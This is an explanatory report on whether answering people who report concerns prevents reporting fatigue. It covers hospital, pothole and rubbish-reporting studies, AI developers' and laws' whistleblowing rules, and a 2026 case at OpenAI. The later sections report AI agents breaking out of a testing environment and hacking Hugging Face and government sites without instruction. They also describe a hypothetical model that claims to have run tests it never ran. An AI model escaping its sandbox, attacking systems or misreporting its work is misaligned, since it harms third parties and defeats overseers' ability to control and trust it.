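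The trial may have underestimated the package's effect, because reports also doubled in the medical and surgical control units. Some staff worked in both kinds of unit, and the state was training people to investigate incidents at the same time. But 40 weeks is a short time to see whether people tire of reporting. Managers received many more reports but no extra time to act on them.

*Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, by Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues, searched for rigorous studies of this kind and found four. One, probably the South Australian trial, compared units with and without a new system and found a significant improvement. The other three tracked reporting before and after a change. One found a significant improvement from nine months onwards, and two found none. Parmelli and colleagues considered the studies too limited to support any advice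 to hospitals.

Training was part of the South Australian package, but it does not reliably raise reporting by itself. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* describes a game meant to teach junior doctors about safety and reporting. At one of the two study hospitals, the researchers found no significant change in whether the doctors said they reported incidents (p = 0.353).

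### A hospital pilot in which reports fell

Feedback is a main part of a more recent package, the SAFE Loop. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, describe how they developed it at a 915-bed hospital in Los Angeles. Nurses on a ward help choose one medication hazard, learn to write fuller reports and report that hazard for a set period. Investigators then interview staff, the ward's leaders decide on a remedy, and the nurses receive the findings and the plan.

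In early 2019, two wards tried a first version, with weekly discussions of the reports. Reports rose from an average of four a week to ten, and the share describing near misses rose from 6 to 47 percent. The researchers counted reports for only seven weeks and had no comparison wards. Safety leaders were also urging nurses to report near misses, so the nurses may have been responding to the request rather than to the feedback.

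The full version did not repeat this result. During a six-month pilot on a different ward in 2022, nurses filed 41 medication reports, compared with 48 in the previous six months, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the nurses had chosen errors at the automated drug cabinet as their hazard, and reports about the cabinet fell from 18 to 8 even though researchers kept visiting to ask for them.

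Seferian and colleagues suspect that their visits gave nurses an easier way to share what they knew. Of the 21 contributing factors the team identified, 20 came up in interviews and four in written reports. Many nurses probably also felt safer speaking to an outsider than writing something their supervisor would read. The hospital therefore learned more about the errors even though it received fewer reports. The ward's leaders acted on what it learned by putting up a "quiet zone" sign at the cabinet and deferring non-urgent calls while nurses gave out morning medicines.

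The pilot is a poor test of feedback in any case, because nurses got the plan by email after the investigation, probably when most or all of the six months had passed. They did get thanks for each report while the researchers were counting, so the pilot comes closer to testing acknowledgement.

A larger trial should be more informative. *Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan to compare the package with the hospital's usual system, and the researchers have since assigned 20 wards at random. Seferian and colleagues described the trial as still under way and knew of no earlier randomised trial of ways to improve hospital incident reporting. But the trial tests the whole package, so even a clear result will not show how much of the effect came from feedback.

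### Potholes in Britain

Public services provide better evidence about repairs. FixMyStreet is a British website that forwards reports of potholes, broken street lights and similar problems to the local council. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto analysed 399,364 reports that 154,957 people filed between 2007 and 2013. Their model of a reporter's decision is almost the same as the earlier rule, pB > c + qL, but has no term for punishment.

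Among people whose first problem appeared on the site as fixed, 24.1 percent reported again, compared with 13.6 percent of the others. Repairs may not explain the whole gap, because reporters themselves had marked about 80 percent of the problems listed as fixed, and people who return to the site to do that are already unusually keen users.

Sjoberg and colleagues therefore left out everyone who had marked their own problem as fixed. They compared people whose problem the council or another user had marked as fixed within 35 days with people whose problem nobody had marked by then. They counted only reports filed between day 35 and the end of the first year. After adjusting for the date, the council and whether the first report included a photograph, they estimated that 18.2 percent reported again after a repair and 11.6 percent without one.

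The main worry is that the groups may have differed in ways other than repairs. People who describe a problem clearly may get faster repairs and also be more inclined to report again. Adjusting for 187 detailed categories of problem barely changed the estimate, so the difference is less likely to come from some people reporting easier problems. Chance is a smaller worry, because the group with repairs contained 3,655 people, enough to estimate its 18.2 percent rate to within little more than a percentage point. The researchers do not claim to have proved cause and effect. They think their estimate is conservative, because the comparison group included people whose problem the council fixed after day 35.

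If the whole difference is causal, and repairs never discourage anyone from reporting again, then a repair persuaded about one person in 15 to report again. Another 12 percent would have done so anyway, and 82 percent did not report again during the period even after a repair. Repairs had a small effect on the total number of reports per person. Attaching a photograph to the first report predicted that total better than getting the problem fixed did, so long-term reporting seems to depend more on the person than on the first experience.

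### Rubbish collection in Kampala

A randomised experiment in Kampala, Uganda, avoids the problem of keen reporters getting better service. The city government wanted to know where its contractors were failing to collect rubbish. Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, recruited residents to report this by text message, one group in November 2015 and another in June 2016. They then randomly chose which neighbourhoods would get a response. Over eight weeks in July and August 2016, the 2,866 residents received 15 prompts about waste in their area.

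In the neighbourhoods that got a response, residents received two to five extra texts a week telling them that the city's waste unit had their reports and was using them to draw up action plans. Staff also phoned them once, and the city drew up a plan for each neighbourhood and set out to act on it. In the other neighbourhoods, nobody replied, and the city did not see the reports until the eight weeks were over.

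| Outcome | No response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 recruits who sent at least one report | 17.5% | 26.7% |
| 2016 recruits who sent at least one report | 34.4% | 38.8% |
| Reports per 2015 recruit | about 0.9 | about 1.6 |
| Reports per 2015 recruit, final two weeks | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The response raised reporting by 79 percent among the 2015 recruits. Among the 2016 recruits, Buntaine and colleagues could not distinguish the effect on the number of reports from zero, over either all eight weeks or the last two.

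The 2015 recruits are especially relevant to reporting fatigue because they had already received seven weeks of prompts in an earlier phase that did not include the response treatment. When they again got no response in 2016, they were half as likely to take part as the newcomers. Fatigue would produce this pattern, although they may have lost interest for other reasons between the two phases. A response brought some of them back.

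Buntaine and colleagues expected the effect to grow with time, because each report gives people new evidence about whether the city will act. But both groups experienced the response for the same eight weeks, so this does not fully explain the gap between them. Under the earlier rule, newcomers may have started with enough hope to keep reporting with or without a response, while many earlier recruits may have dropped just below the threshold. Eight weeks without a response may also have been too short to discourage the newcomers.

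The results barely changed when the researchers excluded the reports that arrived after each week's messages, which suggests that the extra texts weren't working simply as reminders. The researchers also tried to raise reporting in ways unrelated to the city's response, by asking neighbours or local leaders to nominate reporters and by having leaders announce the reporters' names at public meetings. None of these clearly worked.

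Across both groups, the response added a modest 0.36 reports per person over 15 prompts. It also brought in more messages that staff had to correct or throw away, with the largest proportional rise in unusable ones. Five weeks after the experiment, the people who had received a response did not trust the government more and were no more willing to help test another reporting service. They apparently learned that the city acted on reports about rubbish but drew no wider conclusion about government.

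### Which kind of answer raised reporting

The studies differ a good deal in what they gave reporters.

| Study | Acknowledgement | Explanation | Visible repair | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australian trial | Not separately studied | Newsletters, meetings, some individual replies | Not measured | Shorter form, telephone line, training, more protection from managers |
| 2022 pilot by Seferian and colleagues | Thanks from researchers | Findings by email, late in the process | New sign and call policy, late in the process | Training, repeated requests, interviews |
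| Sjoberg and colleagues | No difference studied | No difference studied | Problem marked as fixed, with an email to the reporter | None |
| Buntaine and colleagues | Weekly texts | General statement that reports fed into plans | City action, not systematically checked | A phone call, reporting totals |

Visible repairs have the best evidence of increasing later reports. On FixMyStreet, contact alone is unlikely to explain the difference between people whose problems were fixed and people whose problems were not, because the second group also received an automatic email after 28 days. But the site told reporters when someone else marked their problem as fixed, so the study cannot separate the effect of the repair from the effect of hearing about it. It offers no evidence that a repair would encourage more reports if the reporter wasn't told about it. The Kampala experiment has the same limitation.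 Buntaine and colleagues deliberately combined messages with action because they thought residents would not believe messages alone and might not connect unexplained improvements with their reports.

None of these studies shows that acknowledgement alone raises volume. In the 2022 hospital pilot, reports did not rise while researchers were thanking nurses, but there was no comparison ward. *Discovering the Hidden Facts of User-Dispatcher Interactions via Text-based Reporting Systems* (2022) examined a system for texting safety concerns to dispatchers and found that users were more responsive when dispatchers were responsive and offered emotional support. This hints that prompt, kind replies matter, but it is only a correlation, and users who write back quickly may also be easier for dispatchers to help.

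The studies also did not test explanation on its own. The South Australian newsletters explained what investigators had found, but they came with too many other changes to isolate their effect. None of the studies tested the effect of telling reporters why nothing will change. This is a serious gap because many reports do not justify a repair, and explaining why is then the best answer an organisation can honestly give.

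Even a willing city can fail to fix what people report. *The Challenges of Using Citizen Reporting to Improve Public Services* describes a separate Kampala experiment in which 50 residents in each of 100 neighbourhoods sent the city a total of 23,856 reports over nine months. Informal waste dumping did not fall. If a city keeps announcing that it is using people's reports but the rubbish stays, the announcements will presumably lose their effect. Successful repairs can also lower the number of reports because fewer hazards remain.

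A trial could separate the effect of explanation from that of repair by handling all reports the same way and varying only the reply. Half the wards in a hospital might receive a bare receipt and the other half an explanation of what the investigators decided. *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions* (Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt, 2011) describes a Swedish trial with a similar structure, which randomly divided the 151 primary healthcare units in one region into two groups. Doctors and nurses in 77 units received three one-page letters about drug reactions during 2008, and those in the other 74 received none. The letters were sent whether or not the recipients had reported anything, so the trial did not test replies, but the same method would work for them.

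Such a trial would have to be large. The South Australian researchers calculated that they needed 10,375 bed days in each group to detect a 50 percent rise from 100 reports per 10,000 bed days. By the same method, detecting a 25 percent rise, which seems more realistic for a change in replies alone, would take about 37,000 per group. A full 900-bed hospital would provide enough for both groups in about three months. In practice the trial would need to run longer, because staff on the same ward influence one another and fatigue takes time to develop.

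### Why professionals may respond differently

The clearest evidence that answering reporters leads to more reports comes from medical residents. Nurses, mechanics and engineers differ from residents in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger.

Professionals often have to report and, like the pilots whose airlines expected a report, may do so whether or not they get a reply. Replies may therefore matter mainly for optional reports. But Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler (2026), in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists*, note that under-reporting of drug reactions persists in Switzerland despite legal obligations, so replies may also help increase required reports.

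Another difference is that professionals may fear that reporting will hurt their careers. People who report potholes don't face that risk, and the first recruits in Kampala knew that the city would receive their reports anonymously. A professional who fears for her job may not want a manager to visit her to discuss her report, and some British pilots did not welcome such talks.

Residents also need the council to resurface a road, whereas hospital staff can often fix a problem themselves. A nurse who finds two easily confused vials stored together, for example, can move one of them. She then has to decide whether a report is still worth the trouble, a dilemma reflected in the title of *Fix and forget or fix and report*, an interview study at a teaching hospital in Ontario. If she does report, the main benefit may be that other wards separate their vials too, which she will never see unless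 someone tells her. Explanations could therefore matter more to her than to a resident who can see that the road is smooth.

Professionals also have more occasions to report. The typical FixMyStreet user filed a single report, and many of those who never returned may not have come across another pothole worth reporting. A nurse is likely to see something reportable again before long. If she stops reporting, that is better evidence that she is unwilling to report, and a good response has more chances to influence what she does. The modest effects among residents therefore don't set an upper limit on the effects among professionals.

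The effect of answering reporters may also depend on how serious the incident was. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, a study of Japanese hospitals, found that the activities associated with more voluntary in-hospital reports differed from those associated with reporting to the mandatory national system, which deals only with deaths. The researchers suggest that after a minor incident, staff may see a new manual or an analysis of causes as a sign that their report succeeded. After a death, the reporter faces a high risk of litigation and may not expect positive feedback. Replies that persuade staff to report near misses may therefore have much less effect on the reporting of fatal errors.

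## What AI developers and laws promise a person who reports a concern

None of those experiments took place at an AI company, and AI developers publish almost nothing about how they respond to people who report concerns. Their policies and a few laws set out what a reporter should hear, but companies may not keep these promises.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from concerns about AI safety. Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 require employers to reply to some people who report concerns.

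| Policy or law | Concerns it covers | What the reporter hears | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Breaches of law or company policy | Receipt, an update, and the outcome as far as privacy and law allow | Receipt in 2 business days, update in 30 days |
| OpenAI, AI safety concerns | Unsafe model behaviour, misuse, weak safeguards | That the review has ended (promised to anonymous reporters) | No deadline |
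| Anthropic, RSP breaches | Possible breaches of the RSP | Follow-up on the report | No deadline for the outcome |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the state's AI transparency law | Status of the investigation and actions taken | Every month |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Receipt, then the action planned or taken and the reasons | Receipt in 7 days, feedback within another 3 months |

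Only OpenAI's row on AI safety concerns covers unsafe model behaviour in general, and it has no deadline.

### Two tracks at OpenAI

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. One of its examples is a model that produces unsafe, biased or misleading outputs, so a report about model behaviour would normally be handled as a safety concern rather than as misconduct, which includes fraud, harassment and other breaches of law or company policy.

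A person who reports misconduct to OpenAI gets the fuller set of promises. OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI updates her within 30 days of her report unless there are extenuating circumstances. It tells her when it has resolved the issue. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may contact her again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated against her.

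When someone raises an AI safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts on the subject to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. The team may conclude that they are or have, or it may escalate the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for acknowledging the concern or reporting progress. It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but elsewhere makes Compliance responsible for communicating outcomes only "to the extent appropriate".

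Suppose an engineer reports that a model keeps claiming to have run tests that it never ran. Compliance could find that the right managers had considered the problem and accepted it, and then tell her only that the review was over. She would know that somebody had read her report, but not whether anyone agreed with her or why the model wasn't being changed. Such a notice isn't closure as defined earlier, because it leaves out the decision.

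OpenAI's stated reason is that AI safety concerns "can be subject to good faith disagreements", so it may not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction. That is a good reason not to promise agreement, but a weak reason to leave out a deadline. The 30-day update on misconduct doesn't require a resolution either, and OpenAI could explain its decision by a set date even if the reporter still disagreed.

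OpenAI has a stronger argument for preferring ordinary discussion. It considers safety concerns hard to evaluate without a lot of context, so it encourages employees to raise them during research, product development and launches. Someone who speaks up in a meeting may get an answer on the spot. Reporting to compliance is mainly for people who are uncomfortable with those discussions or think an issue needs more attention. But some of them will already have raised the concern without success and may be the closest to giving up.

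OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, but they can't judge the reasoning unless someone tells them what it was.

The boundary between the two tracks could be confusing. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from its models, as an example of an AI safety concern. If a team skips a required test, the reporter's right to an update within 30 days may therefore depend on whether the team skipped it on purpose, which the reporter often won't know when filing.

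OpenAI has removed one obstacle to answering people who report concerns. According to OpenAI (2026), employees have been able to report anonymously through its Integrity Line since April 2024, and the company can write back without learning who they are. Neither NASA nor the South Australian hospitals could do this.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to a process for staff to report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document the report and its findings. Its board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including unfounded ones. The commitment does not mention any update for the person who reported.

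In its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, updated in February 2026, Anthropic promises follow-up and says that it tracks reports to closure, but it sets no deadline for telling the reporter the outcome. The update also created a way to ask informally about a possible breach, as Anthropic explained in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. These informal conversations do not start an investigation, so an employee who mistook one for a report could wait for the results of an investigation that had not begun.

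A model can behave badly without anyone breaching the RSP, so the engineer whose model invents test results would probably need another route. Anthropic lists two on its transparency page: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. It gives no reply times for either. Forum posts may get answers within minutes, but if colleagues can read the posts, they can also see which ones get no answer.

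Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it also has a broader internal whistleblowing policy covering violations of law, company policies and its own standards. It did not supply a public copy, so outsiders cannot check whether the policy sets deadlines.

### Monthly updates in California

SB 53 goes further than either company's policy in one respect. According to the text on FindLaw, large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the reporter every month on the status of the investigation and what the company has done in response. Both duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's ban on retaliation also applies to developers that pass the computing threshold but earn less. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified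 only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026, although Anthropic has also published a framework for complying with the law.

The update is due only if the law covers both the person and the concern they report. The channel is for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI says this could include everyone who works on information security, or just a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The law doesn't cover contractors, even though developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use the channel too, but only to report violations of the law.

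The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
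- evade the control of its developer or user.

False claims about test results would rarely meet this definition. A model that broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' computers might meet it if a similar attack could foreseeably cause a billion dollars of damage. A cyberattack that a human directed would not count under the second item, however large. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant danger to even one person. Employees can rarely estimate such harms precisely, and LawAI worries that the high threshold will deter them from reporting.

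Even an employee who qualifies could learn very little, because the law requires the developer to share the status and the actions taken, but not the reasons. A developer could perhaps comply by writing "under review" every month, and reporters might give that as little attention as American pilots give the automated emails they have memorised. LawAI expects the updates to reassure employees that the company takes them seriously, but the experiments described earlier give little support for this if the update only acknowledges the report.

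The duty to list actions may be more useful. If several updates in a row list no actions, the employee no longer has to guess whether the company has acted. LawAI notes that she can then take the matter outside the company if its response is insufficient. An honest update could make her less hopeful about the internal channel but make it more likely that somebody deals with the danger.

The developer must also share disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in the report. Managers who ignore a report therefore risk having to explain themselves to the board. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who doesn't know whether the company has done so may report the failure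 herself, and LawAI argues that this gives the company a reason to keep its staff informed.

However, enforcement is weak. LawAI puts the fine for violating California's whistleblower protections at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is very little for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. It also finds that the state's emergency office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Employees who report externally because their internal reports produced no visible results may therefore see none from their external reports either. The Future of Life Institute lists an Illinois measure, SB 315, with the same monthly duty.

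### Three months in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives employers more time than SB 53 but requires a fuller answer. An employer with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days. It must give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement, or of the end of the seven days if it never sent one. Public authorities that receive external reports have the same deadlines, but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases.

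The Directive defines feedback as information about the action the employer plans or has taken and the reasons for it, so a receipt or a bare change of status is not enough. None of the other promises in the table expressly requires reasons. If managers decide to leave a model as it is, a reporter under the Directive should learn why. No experiment described here has tested this kind of explained refusal.

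Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The right to an answer depends on a possible breach of law. For example, an employee might report that the provider of a very capable model had failed in its duty under the Act to assess or reduce a serious risk. A report of strange or alarming model behaviour that breached no duty would not entitle her to an answer under the Act.

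According to OpenAI's appendix for EU countries, an employee may be protected if she goes to the media after reporting internally or to an authority and seeing no appropriate action within the legal timeframes. The appendix cites the Directive but does not state how long those timeframes are, so an employee who read only OpenAI's policy would not learn that she could expect feedback within three months, or when a failure to act might entitle her to go public.

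### Deadlines at the other developers

The Future of Life Institute rated each developer's whistleblowing arrangements on 29 items, from 0 to 10, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Two items set time limits for replying, based on the Directive and two sets of international guidelines.

| Developer | Overall | Acknowledges within 7 days | Gives feedback within 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
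| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's perfect scores for the two time limits are accurate only for its misconduct track. In its questionnaire, the institute asked companies about their deadlines without distinguishing between kinds of concern, which may explain the mistake. The published results include only one answer, a promise to acknowledge reports within seven days and give updates within 30, and the scores suggest that it was OpenAI's. Its AI safety track would earn zeros for both time limits, which would lower OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 4.6.

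Another of OpenAI's scores looks too low, because the institute gave it zero for two-way communication with anonymous reporters, which the policy provides through the Integrity Line. Correcting both scores would put OpenAI at about 4.8, roughly level with Meta.

The other companies' low scores partly reflect secrecy, because the institute gave zero wherever it had no information. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, though Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation. Meta has a policy that only the people it covers can read. It is also developing a protocol for reports about catastrophic AI risks. These reports would go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, but Meta's description does not cover what the reporter would hear back. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous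 channel. As a French company, it probably has to meet the Directive's deadlines anyway, so its zeros may understate what its staff are entitled to.

The index focuses more on fear than on futility. Seven of its 29 items concern protection for reporters and the people who help them. Its example of good practice is an anonymised survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could meet that standard even if most of its staff thought raising concerns was pointless. The institute says employees should be confident that someone will address their concerns, but it sets no comparable target for that. Fear remains a serious issue. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three dismissed safety researchers accused OpenAI in October 2026 of punishing them for being outspoken or working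 with outsiders, which the company denies.

### Who publishes the results

No developer in the index appears to publish regular counts of reports, the time taken to close them or reporter satisfaction. The institute gave all nine developers zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work, an item that covers outcomes, timeliness, appeals, retaliation and reporter satisfaction. Some may collect these figures privately. Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates, which would be hard to prepare without at least a rough count, and SB 53 requires large developers to show their directors both the disclosures and the responses. But the institute's 16 questions on whistleblowing did not cover how many reports companies had received or how long they took to close them.

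Companies in other industries do publish such figures. The institute says Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Boeing publishes them for its ethics office.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who raise concerns, has been pressing AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 it launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and academics. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after a series of scandals, and Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), four of the six major companies still had not published theirs.

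AIWI treats publishing the policy as the first level of transparency and publishing data on its usage and outcomes as the second. No AI company had reached the second level by then, though Anthropic had come closest. During a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic had informally shared some information about how staff used its reporting system. It had also committed to monitoring and to internal and external reviews of its compliance with the policy.

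AIWI wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, retaliation rates and reporters' satisfaction. Satisfaction would help show whether people felt their report was worthwhile, but a company that surveyed only recent reporters would miss those who had stopped reporting. Neither AIWI nor the institute includes the share of reporters who file again, which would show reporting fatigue most directly. A company that can write back to anonymous reporters could at least ask whether they have reported before and whether anyone explained the outcome.

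AIWI and Coventry University have developed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they use. The survey was still open in June 2026, and AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

Like the hospital surveys, the AIWI survey will depend on people's own accounts of what deters them. AIWI will use questions that only insiders should be able to answer to screen out impostors. But every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. The results may therefore show how common a sense of futility is across these companies, but not whether it is rarer where employers promise a reply by a certain date.

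## The warnings OpenAI employees gave before the 2026 incidents

Until AIWI publishes its survey, outsiders depend largely on journalists to learn how AI companies respond to worried staff. On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about how the company was testing its newest models. The executives replied, but the employees say no new protections followed. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models attacked other organisations.

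### The emails and the reply

The most serious attack came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's models also hacked or tried to hack other organisations' systems, including US government websites. Nobody had instructed them to.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that the two employees had emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the full text, which DT Next republished, executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

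Two employees also told the Times that staff had been raising concerns about testing for months, and had asked about vulnerabilities in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly each time.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes security reports and concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting safety issues, and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster". As quoted, he did not dispute the exchange with the two employees or name any protection that followed it.

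The Times saw the emails, so there is good evidence that the employees gave the warning. The claim that no protections followed relies on unnamed staff, who had no permission to speak publicly and may not have known about every change. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses.

The account also does not show that better monitoring would have prevented the July attack, although it might have revealed the agents' behaviour sooner. Executives at a company like OpenAI probably receive many warnings, and journalists are most likely to hear about those that preceded a disaster. It is hard to judge how unreasonable the executives' decision was at the time without knowing how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster.

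### An answer without action

The employees received feedback, but they said no action followed. Unlike a nurse who never hears back about a report, they knew that someone had read their warning and why testing would continue.

The reason given for a refusal affects how much it discourages the person who reported the concern. If executives had told the employees that they had checked the monitoring and found it adequate, the employees would have learned something about that one concern. A reply that the release date comes first also applies to any other concern that would take time to fix.

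Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee has the frightened nurse's reporting threshold of 36.4 percent. She expects executives to act on 60 percent of concerns that are quick to fix and 40 percent of those that would delay a release. If the reply lowers her expectation for concerns that would delay a release to 20 percent, she will stop reporting them but keep reporting the ones that are quick to fix. The number of reports she files might barely change, even though the ones she withholds could be the most serious. British pilots described something similar when they said it was pointless to report dangers that arose from commercial pressure.

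There is no sign that the two employees stopped reporting. Staff apparently kept raising concerns about testing for months, which is some evidence against rapid reporting fatigue. But the Times, like the researchers who interviewed the pilots, may have heard mainly from people who had not given up.

The employees wrote directly to executives, who had the power to act, so their case doesn't show how well OpenAI's formal channel works. The written policy for that channel sets no deadline for answering AI safety concerns.

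### Researchers outside the company

Outside security researchers told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their findings too. In July, the security company Hacktron reported that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems using an Anthropic model. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared chat that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

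In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report languished in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500.

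Pusateri's claim of immediate action could be true of the Hacktron case, because a company can repair a flaw quickly while scolding the people who found it. The claim is harder to reconcile with Wardle's account, although less than a month passed between his report and OpenAI's public acknowledgement of the fix. Wardle used a formal channel, though one for outsiders, and got results by going outside it.

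### What OpenAI and others changed afterwards

According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, after the attack. OpenAI also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people told Reuters that it had not done so before, even for the environments where researchers test new models. Employees who had asked for more protection may welcome these changes, but because the changes came after the attack, staff could conclude that the company acts only once something has gone wrong.

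On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. This was a visible and expensive response to something staff had found. But the researchers may have been testing the model as part of their job, and managers who act on test results may not act on a warning they didn't ask for.

In a post from early November, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, OpenAI promised to more than quadruple its rewards to outside researchers for critical findings. The increase addresses Wardle's complaint about low payment, but not the delay.

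OpenAI has also invited outside assessors into the company, which might give staff another place to take a concern. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. An assessor could, in principle, check an employee's concern against internal records and publish a finding, so the employee would see a result.

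The terms make this difficult in practice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which forbid Apollo to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. An employee who fears her managers is unlikely to use such a channel. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees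 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic has given its staff a more permissive rule. It agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except on certain subjects such as model architectures, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times.

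The rules on talking to outsiders are in dispute at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired at the start of October, says the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, because staff no longer knew what was allowed.

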